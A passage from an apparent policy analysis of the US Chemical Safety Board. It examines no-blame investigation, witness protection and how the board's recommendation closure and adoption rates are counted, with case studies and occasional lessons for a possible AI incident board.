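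The summaries take few resources to produce because the companies do the investigating. Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Publishes Volume 4 of Their Incident Reports Series* (2026) says that the companies' reports fall short of the CSB's technical standards and readers have to work out the lessons themselves because there are no recommendations. A company also has an interest in how it describes the cause of its own accident, especially when the CSB will publish the description under the plant's name.

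Even so, the summaries can reveal a pattern that no single company would see. In February 2025, contract workers at PBF Energy's refinery in Martinez, California, opened a pipe joint on a system that was still in use. The resulting fire caused about $924 million in damage. In May, a maintenance worker at an Olin plant in Freeport, Texas, took apart a fitting on a live chlorine line because the operations team had shut off and tagged a nearly identical set of pipes instead. About 8,000 pounds of chlorine escaped. The CSB connected both accidents with one it was already investigating at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, where two people died in October 2024 after workers opened the wrong joint.

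### Does removing blame bring out the facts?

The case for no-blame investigation depends on four claims: people involved in an accident fear blame, this fear makes them withhold facts, protection leads them to disclose those facts, and knowing the facts prevents similar accidents. Each of the first three claims could be true even if the next is false.

Witnesses often have good reason to fear that what they tell investigators will be used against them. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, Robert Kaluza, a BP supervisor on the rig, refused to testify at a Coast Guard hearing and invoked his right not to incriminate himself. Prosecutors later charged him with manslaughter, then dropped that charge, and a jury acquitted him of a lesser one. The same fear may keep staff at AI companies from speaking to outsiders. Still, many people do talk to investigators, as they did at Texas City, although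 the board had the power to subpoena them.

Nobody can count the facts that witnesses leave out from fear, but aviation officials have acted as though the number is large. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake, and United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national scheme for reporting such events. In 1976 it handed the scheme to NASA, because pilots might not confide in an agency that could suspend their licences.

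Some facts go unreported for reasons other than fear. United kept quiet because it had no routine for telling its competitors. Fear also doesn't explain most of the gap in hotline reports to the CSB if the law often didn't require a call. An investigator can fix such problems with a reporting rule, without promising anyone protection.

The most striking evidence that protection works comes from Denmark. In 2001 it made reports from pilots and air traffic controllers confidential and promised not to punish those who reported promptly. Controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and they filed 980 in the first year of the new system. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so confidentiality doesn't explain the whole increase. Most of the reports also concerned minor events, and a controller who admits to a small mistake has less to lose than a supervisor does after an accident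 that kills 11 people. NASA's scheme doesn't extend confidentiality to reports of accidents or crimes, which it passes on.

An English court case suggests that it matters which material the law protects. In 2014 the Court of Appeal let the family of a passenger killed in a vintage biplane use the official accident report in their suit against the pilot. The government and the airlines' trade association had argued that this would make witnesses less willing to help investigators. Other rules protect the witness statements behind the report, and the ruling did not open them up.

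It seems sensible to protect witnesses' statements more than the investigator's conclusions, because a frightened witness probably cares more about who will read their words than about whether a jury sees those conclusions. Congress did nearly the opposite for the CSB by keeping its conclusions out of damages suits and leaving its records open by default.

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety, goes furthest to protect witnesses. The Health and Care Act 2022 gave it a "safe space". Witnesses who refuse to answer without a reasonable excuse can be prosecuted, but disclosing what they say is also an offence, with few exceptions. HSSIB may pass on information to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients. The High Court can order disclosure if it decides the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations.

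| | CSB | US air accident investigators (NTSB) | HSSIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it compel evidence? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can people use its conclusions in a damages suit? | No | No | Only if the High Court allows it |
| Who can see the evidence it collects? | Regulators, Congress and the public, except for trade secrets | Much of it is public, but not cockpit sound recordings | Almost nobody outside HSSIB |

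HSSIB began work in October 2023 and carries out relatively few investigations, so it is hard to measure whether its safe space has made witnesses more candid.

An investigation's findings can prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. After the Dulles crash, the FAA required airlines to fit large aircraft with a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Flying has become much safer since then, but no-blame investigation may not be the main reason, because the rule was binding and engines, radar and training also improved. In the chemical industry, the similar accidents at Deer Park, Martinez and Freeport happened within eight months. The CSB still had not published its full report on Deer Park by February 2026, so the other two plants could not have learned from it. The case that no-blame investigation helps collect information is therefore much stronger than the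 case that it prevents accidents.

### Does protection shield wrongdoers?

Safe space makes it harder for people who want justice to get evidence. While Parliament was debating the HSSIB bill, the ombudsman who handles complaints about England's health service objected that he would have to go to the High Court to see evidence that HSSIB already held. A bereaved family is in a worse position, because they may know that a nurse has told investigators what happened but be unable to find out what she said.

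Supporters of protection can reply that the nurse might otherwise have told nobody. The family can still sue, obtain the medical records and question her in court, but they lose anything she would have told an investigator without protection and will not repeat elsewhere. Safe space does shield wrongdoers if that is a lot, and is hardly necessary if it is very little. The best argument for it is that most witnesses fall between these extremes, and would have talked without protection but left out the embarrassing parts.

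The objection has less force against the CSB, because its bar leaves the evidence available to others. BP pleaded guilty to a felony and paid a $50 million fine over the Texas City explosion, and the paint maker Yenkin-Majestic pleaded guilty after another explosion that the CSB had investigated. An AI incident board could likewise leave the developer open to lawsuits and prosecution while giving its engineers' statements more protection, since an engineer has more to fear from speaking than a large company does and far less money for lawyers.

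### When the police want the same site

An investigator's promise not to blame anyone may offer little protection if prosecutors can investigate the same accident. Criminal investigators may also get to the evidence first. On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate, and the explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders. The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) and the state fire marshal took control of the site because the fire might have been a crime. The CSB complained to the Senate that they had largely shut its investigators out for about a month, and that ATF had permanently altered the scene by using cranes and bulldozers to search for the source of the fire.

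Each agency had a reasonable purpose. ATF needed to know what had started the fire, and a second team walking through the wreckage could have spoiled evidence for a trial. The CSB wanted to know why a fire at a fertiliser depot could destroy part of a town. The law that created the CSB requires it to coordinate with other agencies that protect public health and safety, but does not specify which agency investigates first when one of them suspects a crime.

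The CSB still produced a useful report in January 2016, without establishing how the fire had begun. It found that the company had kept the ammonium nitrate in wooden bins inside a wooden building with no sprinklers, and that the town had allowed homes and schools to be built nearby. Four months later ATF announced that someone had set the fire deliberately, and offered a reward for information. Even if ATF was right, the CSB's findings about the building and the town hold, because an accidental fire could have caused the same explosion. Losing the site harms an investigation more when the cause is a broken part that the police have moved or taken away.

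Congress gave the NTSB a clearer rule, under which its transport investigations generally take priority over those of other federal agencies. The Federal Bureau of Investigation takes over if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds signs that the cause may have been an intentional crime. Such a rule might not have helped the CSB at West, where nobody could rule out arson in the first weeks, but a senior official would at least have had to make the decision openly. An AI incident board would need a similar rule, since misuse and malfunction can be hard to tell apart at first. It would have an advantage over the CSB, because the police and the investigators can each copy an activity log.

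## How often are its recommendations carried out, and what do the figures count?

By late 2026 the CSB had issued 1,061 safety recommendations and closed 932 of them, or 88 percent, according to its website. The agency reports this share as a measure of its performance. The adoption rate, the share of recommendations that recipients have carried out to the CSB's satisfaction, is lower because the CSB also closes a recommendation when it gives up on a recipient who refused or never answered, or when the plant concerned has shut. The adoption rate was 66 percent in January 2017 and was probably between 70 and 80 percent in 2026.

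### What the labels mean

CSB staff follow each recommendation from the day the board issues it. They assess what the recipient sends back and propose a label, which the board votes on. An older version of the CSB's rules required staff to follow up at least every six months. The table gives the CSB's explanation of each label and the number of recommendations that had it in January 2017, from the CSB's *Recommendations Statistics*.

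| Label | Meaning | January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Open: awaiting response or evaluation | The recipient has sent nothing substantive, or the CSB has yet to judge the reply | 120 |
| Open: acceptable response | The recipient plans an action that would meet the aim | 52 |
| Open: unacceptable or no response | The recipient disagrees or has not answered within 270 days, but the board still hopes to persuade it | 17 |
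| Closed: acceptable action | The recipient has done what the board asked | 501 |
| Closed: acceptable alternative action | The recipient has met the aim in another way | 8 |
| Closed: exceeds recommended action | The recipient has done more than the board asked | 14 |
| Closed: unacceptable action or no response | The recipient disagrees, offers too little or has not answered within 270 days, and the board has given up | 23 |
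| Closed: no longer applicable | Events have overtaken the request, for example because the company went out of business | 44 |
| Closed: reconsidered or superseded | The board accepts the recipient's objection or has issued a better recommendation | 9 |

A recipient that ignores the CSB for 270 days can expect nothing worse than an "unacceptable" label. The board then keeps the recommendation open if it guesses that more letters would help, and closes it otherwise. Keeping it open lowers the closure rate and closing it raises the rate, even though the recipient has behaved the same way in both cases.

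The largest open category includes both recommendations whose recipients have not replied and those whose replies the CSB has not yet evaluated, so an outsider cannot tell from the label whether the recipient or the CSB is responsible for a delay. Three recommendations that followed a chemical fire in Louisiana were still in this category in 2026, about three years after the CSB issued them.

### Three adoption rates from one table

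Recipients had carried out 523 recommendations by January 2017, counting all three kinds of successful closure. That is 66 percent of the 788 issued, 87 percent of the 599 closed, and 96 percent of the 546 closed recommendations that remain after excluding those that no longer applied or that the board had reconsidered.

The 96 percent figure is the most favorable, and it depends on the board's practice of keeping some refused recommendations open. Including the 17 open recommendations that received an unacceptable response or none lowers it to 93 percent. The 66 percent figure understates adoption because it counts a recommendation issued a month earlier as a failure. If we exclude the 53 recommendations that no longer applied or that the board had reconsidered, the eventual adoption rate would be 71 percent if recipients acted on none of the open recommendations and 97 percent if they acted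 on all of them.

The best measure of how much of the CSB's advice was in practice at a given date is the share of all its recommendations that had been carried out by then. The CSB's headline totals don't include this share. Its current statistics page offers a spreadsheet, whereas the 2017 page had a summary by label.

Recipients have carried out at most 856 of the 1,061 recommendations issued by late 2026, or 81 percent, based on the totals and the 76 recommendations that the board had closed without action by January 2017. The real figure must be lower, because the board has closed others without action since then. If recipients carried out 71 percent of the recommendations closed after January 2017, the same share as in the five years to September 2019, the adoption rate is now about 72 percent. If they did as well as in the CSB's earlier years, it is about 77 percent.

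### Why the closed share has risen

As of 2006, the CSB had closed fewer than half of its recommendations. The earliest totals below come from the EPA Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Should Track Adherence to Closed Recommendations* (2007), and those for 2010 come from Safety+Health's *CSB not doing enough to implement recommendations, OIG says*. The rest come from the CSB, including the counters on pages such as *Board Votes*, *Records Details* and *News Release Sign Up*.

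| Date | Issued | Closed | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | 379 | 176 | 46% |
| December 2010 | 588 | 370 | 63% |
| January 2017 | 788 | 599 | 76% |
| December 2020 | 841 | 708 | 84% |
| Spring 2024 | 990 | 834 | 84% |
| September 2025 | 1,025 | 902 | 88% |
| Mid-2026 | 1,047 | 927 | 89% |
| Late 2026 | 1,061 | 932 | 88% |

The share of recommendations closed rose between 2017 and 2020 mostly because the CSB issued fewer new ones. It issued only 53 in those four years, after averaging about 33 a year over the previous six. If it had kept to that average and closed the same number, about 77 percent would have been closed at the end of 2020. From then until spring 2024 it issued 149 and closed 126, and the share did not change. In the year to September 2025 it issued 25 and closed 51, and the share rose again.

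The closure rate therefore tends to fall when the CSB does its main job of investigating accidents and issuing recommendations. According to the CSB's *RSS Feeds*, the total issued rose by seven in the summer of 2026 while the number closed stayed at 927, and the rate fell from 89 to 88 percent. If the CSB stopped investigating and only worked through its open recommendations, the rate would climb towards 100 percent.

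The share of closed recommendations that had been carried out also fell between the first and third of the three surveys CSB staff have published. CSB's *Fiscal Year 2010 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2010) lists 78 closures from January 2007 to September 2009, of which recipients had carried out 68, or 87 percent. Tinney's *Fiscal Year 2015 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2015) lists 201 closures over the next five years, with at most 176 carried out, or 88 percent. CSB's *Fiscal Year 2020 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2022) lists 156 closures in the five years to September 2019 and classes 45 of them as "unimplemented", which leaves 71 percent.

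So the board was closing a larger share of its recommendations, but a smaller proportion of those closures were successes. The 2022 report does not divide the 45 into refusals, requests that no longer applied and requests that the board had reconsidered, so the fall may partly reflect the board closing old recommendations. In one vote in October 2020, for example, the board closed four recommendations to AL Solutions, the owner of a plant where a dust explosion had killed workers, as unacceptable or unanswered. These closures raised the closure rate as much as four successes would have.

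Some recipients act eventually. The CSB sent the Defense Department two recommendations in September 1998 and closed both as acceptable in January 2008. In March 2003 it asked the International Code Council, which writes model building and fire codes, to revise its fire code, and that recommendation was still open in autumn 2026, according to CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates*. Safety+Health reported that almost a quarter of the 218 recommendations open in December 2010 had been open for more than five years.

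A recommendation to a plant also lapses if the plant shuts, which closes the case without making anyone safer. Recommendations that lapsed in this way made up 7 percent of the total in January 2017. An AI incident board would probably have more of them, because developers replace models much faster than oil companies replace refineries. A recommendation about a single model could be obsolete before the developer responded.

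### The board marks its own work

The CSB writes each recommendation and alone decides whether the recipient has done enough. It then reports the closure as an achievement, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Its accountability report for 2025 describes all 902 closures to that date as successful, although they include cases where the recipient refused the recommendation.

The standard for "acceptable action" leaves room for judgement. In one CSB explanation, the term means that the recipient did what the original recommendation specified. In *Recommendations*, CSB's full public list, it means that the action "meets the objectives envisioned by the Board". The looser wording may be sensible, because an engineer at the plant may know a better way to remove a hazard than the one in the report, but it also makes it easier for CSB to accept a weaker measure.

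There are signs that the board scrutinizes responses to its recommendations. As of January 2017, it had marked 40 open and closed recommendations as unacceptable or unanswered. It has also kept the fire code request open for 23 years, even though closing it would have improved the statistics. The board publishes summaries of its status decisions, so readers can check individual cases.

In 2006 the inspector general independently checked 35 of the 176 closed recommendations, which had gone to eight plants and companies, four state agencies and the EPA. Auditors interviewed the recipients by phone or in person and collected records to confirm their answers. All 13 recipients were still following the recommendations. This is good evidence that the recommendations closed as successful in the early years had been carried out, though the auditors chose the sample with help from CSB staff and not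 at random. It provides little evidence about the several hundred recommendations closed since.

The auditors also asked the recipients why they had followed the recommendations, and allowed more than one reason. Eight of the 13 said it was the right thing to do, seven said the recommendation made sense, three said they would have done it anyway, and only one said the CSB's report had persuaded them. Recipients complained that the CSB often recommended things they had already planned or finished. Some of the 523 successes in the 2017 table must therefore be changes that the CSB did not cause, and neither the closure rate nor the adoption rate separates them from the rest. How many is unclear, because 13 answers are too few for a reliable percentage and companies may like to present a safety improvement as their own idea.

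### Easy requests raise the rate

Each recommendation counts once, however much work it involves. After two workers at a Union Carbide plant in Louisiana were overcome by nitrogen, the CSB asked the company to post warning signs at the openings of tanks and pipes. That request counts the same as one to revise a national fire code. The count is also somewhat arbitrary because the CSB can combine several actions into one recommendation. In 2023, a single recommendation asked the EPA to carry out five recommendations from Congress's auditors.

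The 2022 follow-up report gives some idea of how much a recommendation's success depends on the kind of request. It groups the 156 closed recommendations by purpose and counts the successes in several groups, so their success rates can be calculated.

| What the CSB asked for | Closed, October 2014 to September 2019 | Carried out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell others about a hazard | 4 | 4 | 100% |
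| Change an industry guide or standard | 34 | 28 | 82% |
| Fix a site or company, improve enforcement, do research, or other | 87 | 61 | 70% |
| Change a federal, state or local regulation | 31 | 18 | 58% |

The numbers are small, and the third row probably includes plants that closed before they could comply. Still, the order is unsurprising. Telling others is quick. In May 2026, for example, the CSB asked a trade association to alert its members to an explosion in Louisville, and by the autumn it had closed the recommendation as acceptable. A new regulation takes years and may face opposition from the companies it would bind. An investigator could therefore raise its adoption rate by asking for more alerts and fewer regulations, but it might then prevent fewer accidents.

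PEER's *Decline in Number and Scope of CSB Report Recommendations*, written after a change of leadership in 2018, argues that the CSB had begun to ask for less. It compares 12 investigations under Rafael Moure-Eraso, who chaired the board from 2010 to 2015, with six that began and ended under Vanessa Sutherland, who took over in August 2015 and left in June 2018. The average number of recommendations per investigation fell from 8.4 to 2.8. The earlier investigations produced 24 recommendations for changes to regulations, and the later ones produced none. Recommendations for changes to industry standards fell from 14 to three.

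The averages make the decline look steeper than it was, because a single investigation, of a fire at a Chevron refinery, produced 37 of the 101 recommendations in the earlier group. The median number per investigation fell only from four under Moure-Eraso to three under Sutherland. The loss of regulatory recommendations is stronger evidence of a decline. Even without the Chevron case, the earlier group had 11 of them, spread over five investigations, and PEER notes that four more reports begun under Moure-Eraso and finished under Sutherland also had none.

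The memo's author had been the CSB's managing director under Moure-Eraso, and so was not neutral. PEER had earlier reported in a press release that the agency was trying to dismiss its managing director. The author also decided which investigations to attribute to which chair. The memo does not claim that the CSB narrowed its requests to improve its figures, and some accidents may call for no new regulation. Whatever the reason, a board that makes fewer difficult recommendations will tend to have a better closure rate a few years later, and the CSB's rate improved during this period.

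### Does the practice last?

A company can satisfy the board, receive its closure letter and then let the new procedure lapse. The inspector general recommended in 2007 that the CSB check a sample of closed recommendations every three years, and the CSB decided to do so every five. For each survey, staff excluded recommendations that had been closed without being carried out. They also excluded changes to industry standards, because they thought a standards body was unlikely to reverse one. They then chose important recommendations from the rest and mailed the recipients a short questionnaire.

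The CSB sent its questionnaires to only seven recipients in the 2010 survey and nine in each of the later ones. This kept it below the limit set by a federal law meant to reduce paperwork, under which an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more members of the public in a year.

In 2010 all seven recipients replied that they still followed the recommendation. One admitted that its programme had struggled until senior managers reviewed it in 2009, so a questionnaire sent a year or two earlier might have found a lapse. In 2015 staff checked 16 recommendations, ten through questionnaires and six through public sources such as regulations, and found all of them in effect. The 2020 survey found 15 of 18 still in effect, and at least one of the other three had lapsed because the plant had closed. Chevron declined to answer questions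 about four further recommendations. Counting all four as lapsed would lower the result to 15 of 22, or 68 percent.

Altogether, 38 of the 41 recommendations with a known outcome were still in effect. That is encouraging, especially because staff focused on continuing duties such as audits and training, which are easier to abandon than installed equipment. But companies reported on themselves by post and had little reason to admit that they had stopped following a recommendation. Both later reports conclude that CSB recommendations in general remain in effect after closure, but their small, hand-picked samples don't support such a broad conclusion.

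CSB staff also had doubts about the surveys. The 2010 survey took about 100 hours of work, and its report says the results "yield little information of value" about preventing hazards nationally. The staff suggested comparing conditions before and after a major set of recommendations, for instance in refineries. The 2015 and 2020 surveys still used the questionnaire, which their reports say was not designed to measure the effect of the recommendations.

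### The comparison with transport

The NTSB, the transport investigator, publishes a more useful headline figure. Its accountability report for 2025 states that 82 percent of the 15,682 recommendations it has issued since 1967 are closed with an acceptable status. Because this is a share of all recommendations issued, the comparable CSB figure is 66 percent in 2017, or probably 72 to 77 percent now. Comparing the NTSB's figure with the CSB's 88 percent closure rate would make the CSB look more successful.

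Much of the difference comes from open recommendations. The NTSB had 1,143 open in September 2025, about 7 percent of its total, while the CSB had 24 percent open in January 2017. Recipients had carried out about 88 percent of the NTSB's closed recommendations and 87 percent of the CSB's. The NTSB has had three more decades to close its old recommendations, so the two boards may have been about equally persuasive up to 2017. The CSB's weaker results for the five years to September 2019 suggest that it may have fallen behind since.

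The NTSB's labels resemble the CSB's, but they take more account of delay. The NTSB's *Status Definitions* allows the board to mark an open response unacceptable if it believes the recipient is acting too slowly. The CSB's definitions have no such provision, and its 2003 fire code request is still labelled as having an acceptable response. The NTSB also reports its failures more openly. Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists in an appendix the recommendations to the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard that the board closed that year as unacceptable.

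## Who acts on the recommendations, and have accidents become rarer?

Most companies and standards bodies that receive a CSB recommendation eventually act on it. California made large changes after a disaster there. Federal regulators have left some of the most demanding recommendations unmet, one of them for 20 years. Reported chemical accidents rose between 2021 and 2025, but it is unclear from the figures whether there would have been more without the CSB.

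### Two companies that ignored the board

The CSB's chair, Steve Owens, says most companies implement its recommendations willingly, and the adoption rates broadly support this. Chevron, for example, carried out all five recommendations it received after a 2012 fire at its refinery in Richmond, California, according to the CSB. Companies that never answer are a harder test of the board's influence, and it faced two of them at almost the same time.

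Didion Milling runs a corn mill in Cambria, Wisconsin, where dust explosions in May 2017 killed five workers and seriously injured 14. At Yenkin-Majestic's paint and resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, flammable vapour escaped around a poorly designed access cover on a kettle in April 2021 and exploded, killing one worker and injuring eight. The CSB sent its recommendations to both companies in December 2023.

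| | Didion Milling | Yenkin-Majestic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | Nine | Five |
| First reply | Lawyers' letter, July 2024 | None |
| CSB publicly criticises the lack of action | 11 August 2025 | 19 October 2026 |
| Outcome | All nine carried out by August 2026 | None carried out; company dissolved in August 2026 |

Didion's lawyers argued that the steps it was taking under an OSHA settlement also dealt with the CSB's recommendations. The CSB (2025) replied that OSHA's citations covered only breaches of its rules, while the CSB's recommendations also addressed weaknesses in safety management, whether or not they broke a rule. The CSB wrote again in September 2024, and followed up with phone calls and emails that nobody answered. On 5 August 2025 it offered the company a last chance to respond before the board considered closing the recommendations as unacceptable. Six days later it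 described the correspondence in a news release. Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Chastises Didion Milling for Not Addressing Recommendations* (2025) called this an unusual step.

Didion began to cooperate that month. A year later, CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Closes Didion Milling Recommendations* (2026) announced that the company had carried out all nine recommendations. It had set up a dust management programme, installed engineered safeguards and improved its emergency plans and protective equipment. According to a summary of the board's file by its general counsel, Messer, Didion had used outside help to analyse the dust hazards in every building and unit that processes combustible dust, and had adopted a policy of revisiting the analysis at least every five years.

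The timing is good evidence that pressure from the CSB worked, since Didion had given no adequate answer for 20 months. It is weaker evidence that publicity worked, because the private ultimatum and the public criticism came less than a week apart, and the CSB credits "certain actions by the CSB last year" without saying which. Didion's legal troubles explain the timing less well, since the Justice Department had announced prison sentences for three former executives in February 2024, 18 months before Didion changed course. Chemical Processing's *CSB Says Didion Milling Has Not Implemented Safety Fixes* (2025) reports that the company had received a fine of more than $10 million and five years' probation for falsifying environmental and sanitation logs. Being on probation may still have made the company more sensitive to public criticism from a federal agency.

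Didion may also have made some of the changes before the CSB recommended them. In December 2023 it told Chemical Processing that the CSB's report contained many factual errors, and that the company had already adopted most of the recommendations when it built a new mill in 2018, five years before the CSB issued them. If Didion was right about the mill, part of what the CSB obtained in 2025 and 2026 was proof of that earlier work.

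Yenkin-Majestic never answered the board's five recommendations, which the board formally labelled as unanswered in September 2025, according to Messer. The CSB (2025) released a video about the explosion that December and sent further letters in February and September 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026). OSHA had proposed penalties of about $710,000, according to IMPO's *Ohio Resin Maker Pleads Guilty in Fatal Explosion Case*, and the company pleaded guilty to negligent endangerment on 1 September 2026. Salley (2026), in *Safety board*, quotes a senior CSB official who called the continued silence "especially disturbing" after that plea.

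Yenkin-Majestic demolished the wrecked resin plant and sold its businesses, and it dissolved on 18 August 2026, according to Painting & Coating Industry's *Yenkin-Majestic Pleads Guilty in Fatal Resin Plant Explosion Case* (2026). The CSB publicly criticised the company two months later, too late to put much pressure on it. Some of its advice, such as giving workers flame-resistant uniforms, might still be useful to the new owners, but the CSB had addressed it to the old corporation. An AI incident board could lose a recipient in the same way if a start-up failed or sold its model.

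The two cases suggest that public criticism can help persuade a company to act on recommendations if it intends to stay in business, and that the criticism should come early. The CSB waited 20 months to criticise Didion and almost three years to criticise Yenkin-Majestic. Two cases cannot show how often public criticism works, especially since the CSB chose which companies to name and when. A fair test would compare companies the CSB named with unresponsive companies it did not name.

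### What the oil industry's standards body changed

API wrote three practices in response to the Texas City explosion. The CSB's request about trailers led to Recommended Practice 753, published in 2007, which keeps light wooden trailers out of the area closest to hazardous equipment.

Recommended Practice 754, from 2010, gives companies a common way to count process safety failures. Its top two tiers cover leaks and other releases, ranked by severity, and the lower tiers cover warning signs such as overdue inspections. A company that uses it has less excuse for judging a refinery's safety by slips and falls, as BP did. Recommended Practice 755, also from 2010, limits working hours. Operators on 12-hour shifts during a maintenance shutdown could work up to 14 shifts in a row, whereas the Texas City operators had worked at least 29.

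The CSB had asked API to develop the last two practices jointly with the steelworkers' union. The union withdrew in 2009, objecting to the industry's dominance of the process, and API finished without it. Companies were therefore largely free to decide how strict their own limits would be. A standards body can act without a legislature or a regulator, but the organisations that must pay for a change have a lot of influence over what the body decides.

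The wording of a standard can matter as much as its subject. In 2024 the CSB asked for a standard on remote isolation to use "shall", which marks a requirement, rather than "should", which marks advice. Remote isolation means fitting valves that close automatically or that workers can close from a safe place, so that nobody has to walk into a fire to cut off its fuel. In 2019 three sites without adequate remote isolation equipment had disastrous fires: a storage terminal in Deer Park, Texas, a refinery in Philadelphia and a chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas. The Philadelphia accident did an estimated $750 million in damage, and the refinery never reopened, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

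The CSB sent API its request on 25 July 2024. Messer records that by March 2026 API had supplied a plan, draft wording and a timetable. In May API published a new edition of its practice on refinery valves, which changed "should" to "shall" in several clauses and added requirements for tanks of flammable liquid. According to Messer, the board closed the recommendation as acceptable in July, about two years after the request.

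API has reasons to cooperate. The industry engineers on its standards committees understand the hazard and can choose a remedy their companies can afford. A credible standard may also weaken the case for a new regulation. Even without a new regulation, an API practice can acquire some legal force, because OSHA's process safety rule requires plants to follow generally accepted good engineering practice, and inspectors can use a published standard to judge what counts as good practice.

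It is less clear how widely plants will apply the new valve standard. The CSB had asked for a document covering refineries, chemical plants and storage terminals. The board considers the new requirements broadly applicable, but they appear in a practice whose title refers to refinery valves, and two of the three fires in 2019 were not at refineries. The CSB study behind the request also found that companies had not consistently followed guidance on remote isolation that had existed for many years. Because a stronger document helps only if plants use it, the CSB also asked the two federal regulators to act.

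API is not always this quick. It received six recommendations after the Richmond fire, and the board closed one of them only in March 2026, more than 11 years after the final report. A related request to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which writes standards for pressure equipment, is still open. These are the dates of the board's votes, so the changes may have come earlier.

### How California rewrote its refinery rules

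The Richmond fire began on 6 August 2012, when a badly corroded pipe ruptured. Nineteen Chevron employees escaped from the vapour cloud before or as it caught fire, and about 15,000 people in nearby communities sought medical treatment for the effects of the smoke. The CSB issued 37 recommendations, nine of them to California's governor and legislature.

The CSB wanted the state to make refineries study how their pipes and vessels might corrode or crack, and document why they believed their safeguards would work. It also wanted companies to favour designs that remove a hazard over alarms and procedures that control it. For the regulators, it recommended a shared store of inspection data, public safety indicators for each refinery, and salaries high enough to keep inspectors from leaving for the oil companies they inspected.

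California's new refinery rules took effect in October 2017 and included the corrosion and damage reviews. By then the state had done much of what the CSB wanted, but the board kept the file open for years. It closed the recommendation on safety indicators on 16 March 2026 (Coyle, 2026, in *Review*). The board has now closed all nine of its recommendations to the state as successful.

The board often accepted alternatives to what it had recommended. In its list of the Richmond recommendations, the CSB marks five of California's nine as closed by "acceptable alternative action". Across all recipients, 17 of the 37 have this label. By January 2017 the board had used the label for only eight recommendations in its history. One of the California requests closed this way had asked for a wholesale redesign of the state's rules, with elected worker safety representatives, the power to stop unsafe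 work, public summaries of each refinery's hazards and secure funding for the regulator. Counting that request as a success does not show which of those parts California adopted.

California had more reason to act than a federal agency did. Thousands of its residents had breathed the smoke, and it already had its own workplace safety regulator. Contra Costa County and the city of Richmond had industrial safety ordinances they could strengthen, and the CSB closed all 12 of its requests to them as successful. The CSB was not alone in pressing for change, since the governor had set up a working group on refinery safety. Its main contribution seems to have been to the technical content. It had asked Chevron for damage reviews as an urgent measure, then asked the state to require them at every refinery.

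The rules have not stopped serious accidents. The Martinez fire began with a mistake that a corrosion review is not designed to prevent, and eight months later, in October 2025, an explosion and fire hit Chevron's El Segundo refinery. A rule written after one accident may work well against that kind of accident but do little to prevent other kinds.

### Why federal regulators can reply and then do nothing

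The EPA and the Secretary of Labor must reply to the CSB's recommendations within 180 days and state whether they will start work on a rule or take other action. They must explain their reasons if they refuse a recommendation, accept only part of it, or depart from the CSB's timetable. The law sets no deadline for the action itself, and an agency that explains its refusal has done everything the law requires.

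Combustible dust shows how little this duty can achieve. Flour, sugar, sawdust and many metals can explode when they hang in the air as fine powder. In November 2006 the CSB published a study of the hazard and made five recommendations to OSHA. OSHA carried out four. It revised its rule on hazard information, raised the subject with the United Nations body responsible for chemical labels, trained people to recognise the danger and ran a special inspection programme. It did not issue a standard requiring workplaces to prevent dust explosions, which was the fifth and most important recommendation.

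Fifteen months after the CSB's study, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. OSHA began preparing a dust standard in 2009. In 2013 the board declared OSHA's response unacceptable and put the standard on a public list of its most wanted safety improvements. In 2017, the year of the Didion explosions, OSHA dropped the project from its agenda. Public criticism may have led a milling company to act within weeks, but years of it had not led OSHA to issue the standard.

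The CSB asked OSHA again for a general dust standard in its 2023 report on Didion. AIHA's *Site of 2017 Combustible Dust Explosions Implements CSB Recommendations* (2026), from the professional association for workplace health specialists, notes that this request and two others to OSHA remained open after Didion had completed the nine recommendations addressed to it. The CSB closed its 2006 request for a standard as superseded by the 2023 one. Its public list therefore shows all five of the 2006 recommendations to OSHA as closed, although the United States still has no general dust standard.

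Here too, the standards body acted before OSHA. AIHA reports that the National Fire Protection Association, which writes fire codes, has issued a new dust standard that requires a hazard assessment for all processes and removes exemptions for some equipment, in line with the CSB's recommendations. OSHA has been slower partly because of cost and procedure. An OSHA standard would bind mills, sawmills, metal shops and many other workplaces, and the agency would have to justify the cost and defend the rule against employers who objected.

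Remote isolation allows a closer comparison, because the CSB put the same problem to API, the EPA and OSHA on the same day. It asked less of the regulators than of API. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases New Study* says it asked them to require companies to evaluate the need for remote isolation, but not necessarily to install it. According to Bureaucracy Times, both federal requests were still open on 12 November 2026, when the CSB announced *RIPE for Change*, a video about the three fires of 2019, although API had finished acting on its recommendation months earlier.

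In February 2026 the EPA proposed to weaken its accident prevention rule, which the CSB wants it to extend. The proposal would remove or modify several requirements, including independent audits, analyses of safer technologies and workers' authority to stop work, according to PCI. Some of these requirements would otherwise take effect in May 2027, according to Scientific American's *Back-to-back chemical accidents raise alarm over EPA push to reduce oversight*. The EPA says the changes would save companies roughly $235 million to $242 million a year and remove duplication. It also says there may be no data showing that some of the requirements reduce accidents.

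Federal regulators do carry out smaller requests. After the Richmond fire, the CSB asked the EPA to join inspections and share data with California, and the CSB closed both recommendations as successful. Neither required a new national rule. An investigator has the least influence over regulators when it asks for such rules, which only they can issue.

### What the accident counts show

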